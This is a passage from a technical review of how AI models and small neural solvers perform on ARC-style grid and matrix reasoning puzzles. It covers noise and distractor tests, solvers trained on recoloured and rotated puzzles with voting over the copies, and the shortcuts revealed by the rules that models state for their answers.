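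### Noise in ARC-style grids

The closest experiment on real ARC tasks is in *Impact of Noise on LLM-Models Performance in Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, by Khandalkar, Shinde and colleagues (2025). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on seven tasks that it had solved in more than half of 30 trials. They replaced cells at random in either the inputs or the outputs of the demonstrations with other colours from the same grids, and ran 30 trials for each task and noise level.

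GPT-4o solved many of the unchanged tasks in all 30 trials, but a small amount of noise often reduced its score to nearly zero. The paper gives this amount as 0.05%, which is less than one cell even in a 30×30 grid, so the intended figure is evidently 5%. Telling the model about the noise helped slightly. The paper graphs each task separately and gives no overall retention figure.

Khandalkar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies heavily on memorised patterns. The drop in its score is too large to be explained by variation between repeated runs, but the experiment does not favour memorisation over other explanations. Overwriting a cell can remove part of a relevant object as well as add a distraction. In one of the seven tasks, lines of 8s divide the grid into nine regions, and the rule colours five of them. Random changes to cells break these lines. Noise in the demonstration outputs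 is a bigger problem, because no simple rule then reproduces them exactly. People might still see the pattern, but the study did not test them.

Unsal and Akkus (2025) built simpler puzzles for *EasyARC* and showed them to models as images. Some of the harder levels add specks or a striped background. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to score above 20% on the 500 test puzzles. Most of its successes came from the easy level, and its performance fell when noise appeared or the rule became more complex. These two changes often came together, so a retention figure for noise alone cannot be calculated from the results. In the counting puzzles, for example, the easy level requires the number of coloured cells, while the next requires the size of the largest cluster.

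More recent scores exist for puzzles whose rule is to remove unwanted cells. On the 100 "Clean Up" tasks in the dataset by Mondorf and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B solved 59.4% of test inputs, compared with 63.5% across all 16 concepts. Gemma-4-31B solved 49.8% against 58.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B 37.3% against 45.4%. All three models did somewhat worse on these tasks than overall, but the unwanted cells are not distractors here, and there are no matching puzzles without them. The program that generated the dataset chooses the scene separately from the objects to change, so it could produce such pairs.

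### Irrelevant attributes in matrix puzzles

Raven's matrices are IQ tests in which the solver completes a pattern of figures arranged in rows and columns. The figures vary in attributes such as shape, size and colour, and language models usually receive these as text. I-RAVEN is a widely used set of such puzzles with eight answer options, and I-RAVEN-X is a harder extension.

Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two reasoning models from January 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% on I-RAVEN to 17.0% on the hardest version of I-RAVEN-X, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. The models kept 20% and 29% of their I-RAVEN scores, but the drop can't be attributed to irrelevant attributes alone, because the hardest version also has longer rows, a much wider range of values, and probabilities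 spread over several values in place of exact ones, to imitate uncertain perception.

The same researchers' *I-RAVEN-X* paper reports that reasoning models handled longer rows and wider ranges better than ordinary language models did, but still had great difficulty with uncertainty, which in this design covers both the random attributes and the spread-out values. Those two changes therefore probably caused most of the fall, though the overall scores do not show how much each contributed. Both models are also far weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

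*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that randomly varied relevant attributes, the colours and sizes of pictured objects, within their categories, so a red object stayed red and a small one stayed small. The experiment measured how often models matched scenes by the relation between their objects. Under the strongest variation, Gemma-4-26B's rate fell from about 100% to 92%, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B's fell from about 75% to 50%, so they retained about 92% and 67% of their original rates. The larger model was much more robust. However, variation within a category may be easier to ignore than a new attribute.

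### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Researchers have studied distractors for longer in arithmetic than in abstract puzzles. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) found that irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy, and that telling models they could ignore such information helped. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) then created GSM-NoOp by adding to school-level problems a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% without such statements to 63.1% with them, and that of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, so they kept 66% and 83% of their original accuracy.

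Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence of pattern matching instead of genuine reasoning. But some of the added statements are arguably relevant. A problem in their appendix asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Two models left out the donated items, which counted as an error, but a person might read the condition as an instruction to do so. The added statements also make the problems longer and often add a number, so the drop in scores might have little to do with whether they seem relevant.

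Qu and Gomes tested the second objection. The original GSM-NoOp data were not public, so they wrote new distracting clauses with the help of Claude Opus 4.7 and checked a sample by hand. They also wrote two kinds of neutral filler of the same length, one with the same numbers as the distracting clause and one without any. The table shows how many percentage points each addition cost three models that reasoned step by step:

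| Model | Filler without numbers | Filler with numbers | Seemingly relevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Extra length therefore explains almost none of the loss, and an extra number explains at most a quarter to a third of it. The rest depends on what the clause appears to mean. Qu and Gomes also analysed Llama's internal activity and traced the failure to the stage where the model selects which operations to perform, rather than where it reads the problem or does the arithmetic.

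All three models date from 2024, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current systems. The method applies more widely because each filler isolates one possible cause of the losses.

### Which control isolates which cause

A model that fails after someone adds an object to a grid may have relied on a shortcut, or it may have found the right rule and applied it to the wrong object. It may also have had trouble with a longer input, or the changed task may not have had a clear answer. Each explanation suggests a different control:

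| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut based on colour | Add a small object of the same size in an irrelevant colour | Only the object in the relevant colour lowers accuracy |
| Faulty selection of objects | State the rule in words | The model still changes the wrong object |
| Longer input | Add the same number of cells as plain background | Accuracy falls just as much |
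| Ill-posed task | Show in a demonstration what happens to such objects, and test people | The loss disappears, or people disagree without the demonstration |

The first control is not decisive by itself, because a small blue object is also easier to confuse with a large blue one. In the second control, if the model succeeds once it knows the rule, it had trouble finding the rule, as we would expect if it were using a shortcut. Its wrong answers are also evidence. Recolouring everything blue on many puzzles suggests a consistent shortcut, while occasionally choosing the second-largest object suggests errors in comparing sizes.

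Researchers can also separately score whether a model selects the relevant element. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses 9,052 questions about pictures, each with one relevant image, and compares models' answers with and without irrelevant images. In one version, the model must pick out the relevant image before answering, which shows whether it fails at that step. For a grid puzzle, researchers could similarly ask for the position of the object to recolour, then for the output.

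Researchers can also detect faulty selection from a model's written reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured what share of the attributes mentioned in a model's reasoning belonged to distractors. Accuracy was above 97% when the share was below 20%, and close to zero when it exceeded 50%. Blocking the model's attention to the words for distractor attributes, or to the words for the relevant object, changed accuracy greatly, so the mentions seem to influence the answer and not just accompany it.

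Length is easier to control in grids than in word problems, because an object placed on an existing grid replaces background cells and leaves the number of cells unchanged. The plain-background control is needed when the experimenter enlarges the grid to make room. Grid size can greatly affect accuracy: the small models that Nishat and colleagues trained on small grids lost most of their accuracy on larger ones.

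An ill-posed task can cause a very large drop in accuracy. One task in *PotARCin* has 3×3 grids with one grey cell per row, and the position of the grey cell determines the row's colour. One generator keeps this layout, while another produces wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. Both are consistent with the demonstrations, but nothing in the demonstrations suggests the wider version. Across the benchmark, models' programs were only about 3% accurate on puzzles from the second, broader set of generators. A distractor that goes beyond anything in the demonstrations could cause the same kind of failure, even in a solver that had understood them.

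## Solvers trained on recoloured and rotated puzzles

If a solver has trained on recoloured and rotated puzzles, keeping its score on more of them is weak evidence that it works out rules. Many solvers built for ARC train this way, and many also choose their answers by a vote over transformed copies of the test puzzle, which can hide a remaining dependence on colour or orientation. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small neural network from 2025, solved 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks with a vote over 1,000 copies, but 29.25% when it answered each unchanged puzzle once.

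### What training on transformed copies removes

Augmentation, which adds recoloured, rotated or reflected copies of tasks to a solver's data, makes some shortcuts useless. In the task from the first section, the larger object also had the higher digit, so "keep the highest digit" fitted both demonstrations. If the colours are permuted at random, the larger object has the lower digit in about half of the copies, and a network that follows the shortcut gets those copies wrong during training. High retention after such training can therefore reflect a real property of the solver, which is that its answers no longer depend much on the order of the digits.

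A solver trained on recoloured and rotated puzzles can still use shortcuts that work in every colour and orientation, such as "erase the smaller object" in puzzles with two objects. A change that was not in the training, such as a third object or a larger grid, is a better test.

### Transform, train, predict, reverse, vote

A solver that uses augmentation both in training and when answering typically works in five steps:

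1. It makes many copies of a task, each with one colour permutation and one dihedral transformation (a rotation or reflection) applied to every grid.
2. It trains a neural network on the demonstrations from all the copies. Brief training on a new task's own demonstrations, just before answering, is called test-time training.
3. The network predicts an output for the test input of each copy.
4. The solver reverses each copy's transformation in the predicted grid, so that all the predictions are in the original colours and orientation.
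5. It submits the grid that occurs most often, or the two most frequent grids if the rules allow two attempts.

The correct test output plays no part in any of these steps, so the method does not leak answers.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used test-time training with language models in their 2024 paper *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Liao and Gu describe the approach as fine-tuning a separate model for each test puzzle and augmenting the few available examples to get more training data. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* credits the same work for its majority-voting method.

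### A vote over five copies

Take the rule "extend each dot to the right edge" and this test input:

```
Test input    correct output
0 0 0         0 0 0
5 0 0         5 5 5
0 0 0         0 0 0
```

Suppose a solver can draw horizontal lines but not vertical ones, and draws a line to the right wherever it should draw one up or down. The table shows the answers it would give on five copies of the puzzle.

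| Copy | Correct direction in the copy | Solver's line | Line after reversing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Right | Right | Right (correct) |
| 5 replaced by 2 | Right | Right | Right (correct) |
| Half turn | Left | Left | Right (correct) |
| Quarter turn clockwise | Down | Right | Up (wrong) |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | Up | Right | Down (wrong) |

The correct grid wins with three votes, while each wrong grid gets one. The solver gets full credit, although it fails whenever the line is vertical.

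Suppose an experimenter tests robustness by turning the puzzle clockwise before the solver sees it. The solver applies the same five changes to the turned puzzle, and the vote ends in a tie, with two votes for the correct grid, two for one wrong grid and one for the other. The tie is at least a sign of a problem. But many solvers use all eight orientations, and then turning the puzzle beforehand only changes the order of the copies. The correct grid gets four votes and each wrong grid gets two, whether or not the experimenter turns the puzzle, so retention on such puzzles would be 100% even though the solver cannot draw a vertical line.

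The predictions before the vote contain the missing information. An equivariant solver's answer changes in exactly the same way as the puzzle, so its five grids would be identical after the reversal. Here only three of the ten possible pairs of copies agree. This agreement rate measures how far the solver is from equivariance, and calculating it takes almost no extra computation because the solver has already made the predictions.

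Some of the disagreement may instead be noise between repeat runs, or the task may be ambiguous. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* describes an ambiguous task in which blue lines that pass through a red box turn it blue. The demonstrations do not show whether a line that only touches a box also turns it blue, and the solver's two most frequent answers matched the two possible rules.

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, who compete in the ARC Prize as the ARChitects, instead score each candidate answer by multiplying the probabilities that their model assigns to it in the different copies. Suppose that candidate A has probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 in three copies, and candidate B has 0.35, 0.35 and 0.4. A is more probable in two of the copies and would win a vote, but its product is 0.018, against 0.049 for B, so this method selects B. An answer that is very improbable in one copy can therefore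 lose even if it is the favourite in most of the others. The method still returns a single grid, so its final score also doesn't show how much the model's predictions vary between copies.

### How much the vote adds

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, an analysis from December 2025, measured the effect of voting on a publicly available version of TRM, a network with about 7 million parameters, far smaller than a large language model. The network solved 160 of the 400 public evaluation tasks (40%) with voting and 117 (29.25%) when given only the unchanged puzzles. On at least 43 tasks, then, its answer to the unchanged puzzle was wrong but the winner of the vote was right, so its answers must have differed between copies of the puzzle.

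Vision ARC, the solver in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, has 18 million parameters and treats each puzzle as an image. It solved 35.9% of the same tasks from a single view and 49.8% by voting over 510 views. Submitting its two most frequent answers raised the score to 54.5%. The correct grid was among its 300 most frequent answers on 66.3% of tasks, so on about one task in six it produced the correct grid but a wrong grid got more votes.

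These figures also imply that the views disagreed on at least 30% of the tasks, where the single view gave a wrong answer and some other view gave the right one. Not all of this disagreement is due to colour or orientation, because the views also differ in the grid's scale and position in the image. Two answers count as different if even one cell differs, which may explain why voting helps so much. If the views make scattered errors in different cells, the correct grid can be the most common answer even when most views contain an error.

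Voting seems to have mattered less for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network that the Singapore-based laboratory Sapient published in June 2025. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that using fewer copies in the vote had a limited effect, especially if the network had trained on many copies. This need not conflict with the TRM result, because the TRM analysis compared 1,000 copies with one, and a vote over a few dozen may already provide most of the benefit.

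### What the training copies add

Augmentation during training had a larger effect on HRM. Sapient had used 1,000 transformed copies of each task, but ARC Prize found that 300 gave nearly the same accuracy and 30 came within 4% of the maximum. The network evidently did not need to see most of the millions of possible combinations of colours and orientations. The analysis did not separate recolouring from rotation, and ARC Prize lists as an open question which kind helps more and why.

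The available comparison for TRM comes too early in training to be useful. The December 2025 analysis trained one network with 1,000 augmented copies of each demonstration and another with none, but stopped both after 2,500 of about 778,000 steps. The network without augmentation solved 0.38% of the evaluation tasks. The network with augmentation solved none when limited to one answer per task, but at least one of its 1,000 answers was correct on 1.63% of tasks. These percentages represent only a few tasks, and the networks' ranking could easily reverse later in training.

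Vision ARC's developers measured two other kinds of augmentation. Shifting the grids to random positions raised accuracy from 45.4% to 48.3%, and enlarging them by random whole-number factors raised it further to 54.5%. Enlarging helped more, perhaps because the network's design already made it fairly insensitive to position but not to scale. Every version also trained on recoloured, rotated and reflected copies, so the results do not show how much those copies contributed.

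### Solvers that learn a separate label for each copy

When HRM and TRM answer a task, they receive only the test input and an identifier, not the task's demonstrations. During training, the network learns a list of numbers for each identifier, and everything specific to the task's rule has to reach the network this way. In the TRM analysis, replacing the identifier with a blank or random one reduced accuracy from 40% to zero.

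The correct test outputs were not in TRM's training data, so it could not have memorised them. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* suggests that the identifier works as a key to a stored procedure, which the rest of the network carries out. The score of zero does not directly test this hypothesis about the network's inner workings. Without the right identifier, the network has no information about which rule to apply, so it would fail whatever form the stored rule took.

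HRM's identifiers specify both the task and the transformation, so a recoloured task has a different identifier from the original, and nothing forces the network to treat the two alike. Vision ARC's test-time training similarly turns a new task into 51 versions, each with its own label. These are the original and 50 others made by combining ten colour permutations with each of two reflections and three rotations.

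These designs make an ordinary robustness test impossible. If an experimenter recolours a puzzle in a way that the training did not include, HRM has no identifier for the new version and cannot attempt it. The experimenter would have to train the network on the recoloured task before testing it. That training would create transformed copies drawn from the same pool as before, so retention would probably be close to 100%.

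ARC Prize measured HRM's score at 32% on the 100 hidden (semi-private) tasks of ARC-AGI-1, compared with the 41% that Sapient reported for the public evaluation set. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%. ARC Prize reasoned that a solver overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less on the hidden ones, so the method can solve some tasks its developers had not seen. However, the run included training on the demonstrations of those hidden tasks, so the score does not show how well an already trained network could solve a new puzzle.

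ARC Prize also trained HRM on just the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out 560 others from the ARC-AGI-1 training set and ConceptARC. Accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from the demonstrations of the tasks it was tested on. Vision ARC depended more on other tasks, solving 54.5% with prior training on them and 26.4% without it. The comparison is imperfect because HRM trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together and could learn from one how to solve another, while Vision ARC trained on each task separately.

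### Colours treated alike by construction

Augmentation teaches a network by example that colours are interchangeable, but a network's design can also guarantee it. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* describes SE-RRM, a modified TRM. TRM represents each colour by its own list of numbers, so it must learn separately how to handle a red line and a blue one. SE-RRM uses the same list for every colour. It keeps a separate layer of the grid for each colour, marking the cells where that colour appears, and processes all the layers with the same weights. Swapping two colours in the input therefore swaps their layers, which swaps the same two colours in the output.

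CompressARC, Liao and Gu's solver, also applies this idea to orientation and to the order of the demonstrations. It has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, searching for the shortest description of the puzzle that its network can turn back into the known grids. Along with these, the network produces a grid for the unknown output, which is the solver's answer.

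The network treats all colours alike, so it can tell red from blue only if the description includes information that distinguishes them, which makes the description longer. Liao and Gu give the example of a puzzle whose boxes are coloured by position: red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. CompressARC solved it by storing a small table that links colours to directions. A rule that does not depend on particular colours needs no such table, so the solver favours that kind of rule unless the puzzle provides evidence against it.

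The symmetry has some exceptions. CompressARC handles black separately, and one of its layers does not treat rows and columns exactly alike. SE-RRM starts with identical task information for every colour but can learn to treat colours differently, as a rule such as "turn every 5 into a 3" requires.

The table compares the five solvers on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts per test input. Each solver's developers reported its score.

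| Solver | Parameters | Transformed versions of each task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 1,000 | 41% |
| TRM | 7 million | 1,000 | 44.6% |
| Vision ARC | 18 million | 51 in test-time training | 54.5% |
| SE-RRM | 2 million | 8 (orientations only) | 45.3% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | None | 20% |

SE-RRM thus matched TRM with fewer than a third of the parameters and far fewer augmented copies. The 95% confidence intervals, 40.4% to 50.2% for SE-RRM and 39.7% to 49.4% for TRM, overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that building the symmetry into the model raised accuracy beyond what augmentation achieved. However, SE-RRM keeps a layer for every colour, which makes each step take several times more computation.

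It is harder to tell how much of SE-RRM's performance is due to the symmetry itself. When SE-RRM's developers trained TRM with the same settings as SE-RRM, TRM's accuracy fell to 32.3%. Switching to the symmetric design raised accuracy to 45.3%, but the switch also added a mechanism for comparing colours with one another, and the settings may have suited SE-RRM better.

Their experiments with Sudoku, where the digits really are interchangeable, separate the two factors better. SE-RRM solved 93.7% of 9×9 puzzles and TRM solved 71.9%. A version of SE-RRM with a different list of numbers for each digit still solved 89.7%. Most of SE-RRM's advantage over TRM therefore came from other parts of the design, unless this version had learned the symmetry during training, which the developers consider possible.

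SE-RRM also handled new Sudoku sizes better than HRM and TRM, a benefit that recoloured copies did not provide. After training only on 9×9 puzzles, SE-RRM solved 95.5% of 4×4 puzzles, while HRM and TRM solved none. HRM and TRM cannot attempt 16×16 puzzles because they have no representation for the additional symbols. SE-RRM filled in 52% of the empty cells in these larger puzzles correctly, but it did not complete any of the 216 puzzles.

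Built-in symmetry hurts performance when symbols have fixed meanings. In one set of mazes, one symbol always stands for a wall and others for the start and the end. SE-RRM solved 88.8% of these mazes when each symbol had its own representation and none when the symbols shared one.

Liao and Gu trained a standard image-processing network, a U-Net, on single puzzles in the same way as CompressARC, and it solved only 0.75% of the evaluation tasks. The U-Net differs from CompressARC in many respects besides its lack of built-in symmetries, and they did not test CompressARC without those symmetries. Using randomly transformed copies of the puzzles reduced the U-Net's accuracy on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks from 2.5% to 1%. Augmentation is thus not a reliable substitute for a suitable design, at least when a network has only one puzzle to learn from.

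A solver with built-in colour symmetry should have nearly 100% retention on recoloured tasks, apart from random variation between training runs. SE-RRM nevertheless fails more than half of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and CompressARC fails four fifths of them.

### Augmentation in the ARC Prize competitions

The three highest-scoring teams of 2025 all used test-time training or transformed copies of puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, the winner, NVARC, combined a test-time-trained model in the style of the ARChitects with components based on TRM. The ARChitects came second with a system that scores answers from several perspectives, and third-placed MindsAI combined test-time training with predictions from augmented copies.

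At least one 2026 entry builds directly on this work. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program-search system without neural networks that solves 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks. Combined with NVARC, the system reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

Much stronger 2026 systems may depend less on transformed copies. For example, Frieder describes a program-writing entry that scored 87.22 on the leaderboard. Frieder's summary of why it worked lists model compression, training on its own past runs and a component that revises answers, but not recolouring or rotation. A program that passes the demonstrations does not need a vote across orientations to correct scattered errors in single cells.

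Faisal reports that all the winning solutions of 2026 are open source. Researchers could therefore test them the way ARC Prize tested HRM, by removing any augmentation and scoring individual answers before a vote.

### A legitimate prior or training for the test

Supporters of augmentation can argue that it only supplies knowledge a person already has. Someone who sees a puzzle in blue and yellow doesn't need to be told that the same rule would work in red and green. A network that starts from random weights lacks this knowledge, and recoloured copies are a simple way to provide it. The solver must still find the rule of each new task, and HRM's result on hidden tasks shows that the approach also works on puzzles its developers did not have access to.

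The opposing argument is that the developers, not the solver, worked out which changes leave an ARC task intact. Chollet argued in 2019 that a measure of intelligence should account for a system's prior knowledge and experience, because enough of either can produce high scores without much ability to learn. On this view, a list of permitted transformations is knowledge about the benchmark. The list helps with puzzles whose colours are arbitrary, but it would mislead a solver in a setting like the mazes, where the solver would have to discover for itself that the symbols have fixed roles.

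The first argument is a convincing defence of accuracy scores. People bring far more prior knowledge to these puzzles than a list of rotations and colour swaps, and a solver that uses such a list still has to produce the right grid. But the argument does not show that retention is evidence of reasoning. If developers trained or designed a solver to ignore colour, a recolouring test mainly checks whether they succeeded.

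This also complicates tests of general language models, whose developers rarely publish enough detail about their training data to show whether it included recoloured copies. Tests with distractors and unfamiliar grid sizes would be more informative, if the training data did not include those as well.

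## What models' stated rules and internal representations show

The rule a model states for its answer can reveal a shortcut even when the output grid is correct. Beger and colleagues found that just over 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Conversely, models that receive puzzles as images often state the intended rule but produce the wrong grid.

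### Intended, unintended and incorrect rules

The models attempted all 480 ConceptARC test inputs and had to state a rule in words along with each output grid. The main comparison covers o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each at medium reasoning effort with Python available. The human data come from the original ConceptARC study, in which people saw the puzzles as coloured images and explained the solutions they got right.

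The researchers classified the rules by hand. A rule was correct-intended if it fitted the demonstrations and used the concept the task's designers intended, correct-unintended if it fitted the demonstrations without using that concept, and incorrect if it did not fit them. Four annotators independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of them on average. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.70. The classifications are therefore fairly reliable, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

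The table shows the results when the models received the grids as text. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
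| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 19% of Claude's rules and 7% of people's were unintended or incorrect. The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those raises it to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap between people and the models may be smaller than the headline gap.

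Many of the models' errors also came with unintended rules. The published percentages imply that o3 stated the intended rule about 275 times, with a correct grid in 96% of those cases, and a correct-unintended rule about 137 times, with a correct grid in only 55%. Gemini's rates were almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Under exact-match scoring on a single test input, these two models therefore lost credit for nearly half of their correct-unintended rules and got credit for the rest.

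### A rule that sorts shapes by colour code

One ConceptARC task requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit representing colour, and remove the first two. The rule fitted the demonstrations by coincidence, so the researchers classified it as correct-unintended, although it produced the wrong grid for the test input.

A made-up example shows what a colour permutation would do to such a rule. The three shapes are equally large, so their digits decide the order:

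```
Original
input      correct output    sorting rule
2 2 0      0 0 0             0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0             0 0 0
0 7 7      0 7 7             0 7 7
0 0 0      0 0 0             0 0 0
5 5 0      0 0 0             0 0 0

Colours 5 and 7 swapped
input      correct output    sorting rule
2 2 0      0 0 0             0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0             0 0 0
0 5 5      0 5 5             0 0 0
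0 0 0      0 0 0             0 0 0
7 7 0      0 0 0             7 7 0
```

The sorting rule removes the shapes with the two lowest digits. It gives the correct output only if the middle shape has the highest digit, which happens in a third of all colour permutations. If a task had two demonstrations like this with no colours in common, the rule would fit both in a ninth of permutations.

In most recoloured versions, a model that checked the sorting rule against the demonstrations would have to reject it. It might then find the intended rule, or another that fits by coincidence. If it applied the sorting rule anyway, it would keep the wrong shape, and an experimenter could recognise that error in the output. If the order depends only on size, recolouring would make no difference.

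Recolouring this task could only improve Gemini's score, because its original answer was wrong. In another task, where the solver has to output the middle colour of a row, Claude found the digits that occurred least often and returned the second smallest of them. This happened to be correct, but a different assignment of colours could easily make it wrong. Models that use digit-based shortcuts should therefore gain on some tasks and lose on others after recolouring, and aggregate retention can hide both changes.

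Nobody appears to have recoloured these tasks and collected the models' rules again. GPT-5.2 scored lower when punctuation replaced digits, which is consistent with such shortcuts but has several other possible explanations.

### Shortcuts that recolouring would miss

Many of the unintended rules that Beger and colleagues describe do not involve the order of the digits at all. Each rule in this table fitted the demonstrations of its task:

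| Model's rule | Intended idea | Change that could expose the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the colour with the highest digit upwards over the other colour (o3) | Find the colour that is out of place | Permute the colours |
| Choose the colour whose cells fill the least of the rectangle around them (Claude) | Find the lowest shape in a stack | Make the lowest shape more compact |
| Delete the most frequent colour (o3) | Use the grey shape as a template | Make the grey shape smaller |
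| Give each cell the colour of most of its four neighbours (o3) | Remove specks and keep objects | Put several specks side by side |

Only the first shortcut depends on which digit stands for which colour. Density, frequency and the number of matching neighbours do not change when a puzzle is recoloured or rotated, so these changes would not expose the other three shortcuts.

The models used unintended rules most often for the concept "top and bottom 3D", in which shapes appear to overlap. For this concept, 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all concepts. Few of the models' rules for these tasks mentioned the order of the layers. A test that changes which shape lies on top, while keeping each colour's density the same, would reveal more than recolouring.

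### How much a stated rule proves

The comparison with people is uneven because the models received digits, while people saw colours and so could not have sorted them by digit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the same shortcuts if they had to work from text, but nobody has tested this. The difference in input may also partly explain why people's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values.

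However, the text format cannot easily explain all of the unintended rules. When o3 received images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. It could use Python to turn the images into digits, so the test does not fully remove the numerical encoding.

An unintended rule fits every demonstration by definition, so a solver without human preferences may have no reason to reject it. Choosing one is therefore not necessarily a reasoning error, and the researchers do not call such rules incorrect. The rules matter because they are less likely to work on other puzzles with the same concept.

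A model's stated rules also vary between runs. In the repeat runs on 48 test inputs, a model's three rules fell into the same class in only 54% to 56% of cases, though some of this variation may come from the annotators. The overall share of rules in each class was more stable, so the study supports conclusions about how often a model states unintended rules, but not about how it will solve a particular task. The models date from 2025, and no comparable analysis of the leading models of December 2026 seems to exist.

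Showing that a stated rule produced the answer is the hardest problem. With text input, and excluding unclear rules and invalid grids, the grid matched the stated rule in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. The rules therefore probably had something to do with the answers, but a model could have found a grid in some other way and then described it accurately.

A colour permutation could provide stronger evidence. If a model stated the sorting rule and then, after recolouring, kept exactly the shape that this rule predicts, the rule would be hard to dismiss as an explanation made up afterwards. A different error, or a correct answer, would suggest that the model had used another method or found a new rule for the recoloured task.

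### Colour names that the prompt did not supply

A model's wording can also be evidence of what it was trained on. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC tasks, the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the usual colours for these digits in ARC, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark's name. A model guessing two different colours at random from ARC's ten would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

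ARC Prize concludes that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training. The inference is reasonable, although the paper quotes only one passage and does not report how often the names appeared. The model evidently recognised the format and knew the colour scheme.

A model might learn the colour scheme from public tasks, from software that displays them, or from discussions of how to solve them, without having seen the answer to the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize also uses unpublished tasks for official scores, which makes memorised answers an even less likely explanation.

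*ARC-AGI-3* raises a broader concern than memorised answers. A company could have a model generate ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, possibly for millions of puzzles. The model would then have practised so many similar rules that few test tasks would be unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not, and Chollet and colleagues refer to new forms of benchmark contamination. The colour names are consistent with this account, but they would also appear if a model had only read about ARC. A recolouring test would not distinguish between these explanations, because a model could translate the new digits into their usual colour names and reason as before.

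### Correct rules with wrong grids

A model can find the rule and still give a wrong answer. When Beger and colleagues also gave the three models the ConceptARC puzzles as images, accuracy fell sharply, but the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The table shows both rates as shares of all 480 test inputs, with the rule figures for text calculated from the published percentages.

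| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When puzzles were presented as images instead of text, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but how often it found the intended rule fell by only 17 points. Gemini shows the same pattern. For both models, accuracy overstates how often they found the intended rule with text and understates it with images. Claude's rate of finding the intended rule fell almost as much as its accuracy, so images seem to have made it harder for Claude to find the rule as well as to apply it.

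Many of the failures involved misread images. The models got the size of a grid wrong, placed objects slightly out of position or confused colours. The researchers identified such errors in 49% of o3's answers to the image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy with images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grids.

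Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that perception is the main obstacle for models that solve such puzzles from images. To test this, they split the task into two stages. A model first described each image in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions could not contain hints from comparing images. A model then solved the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images.

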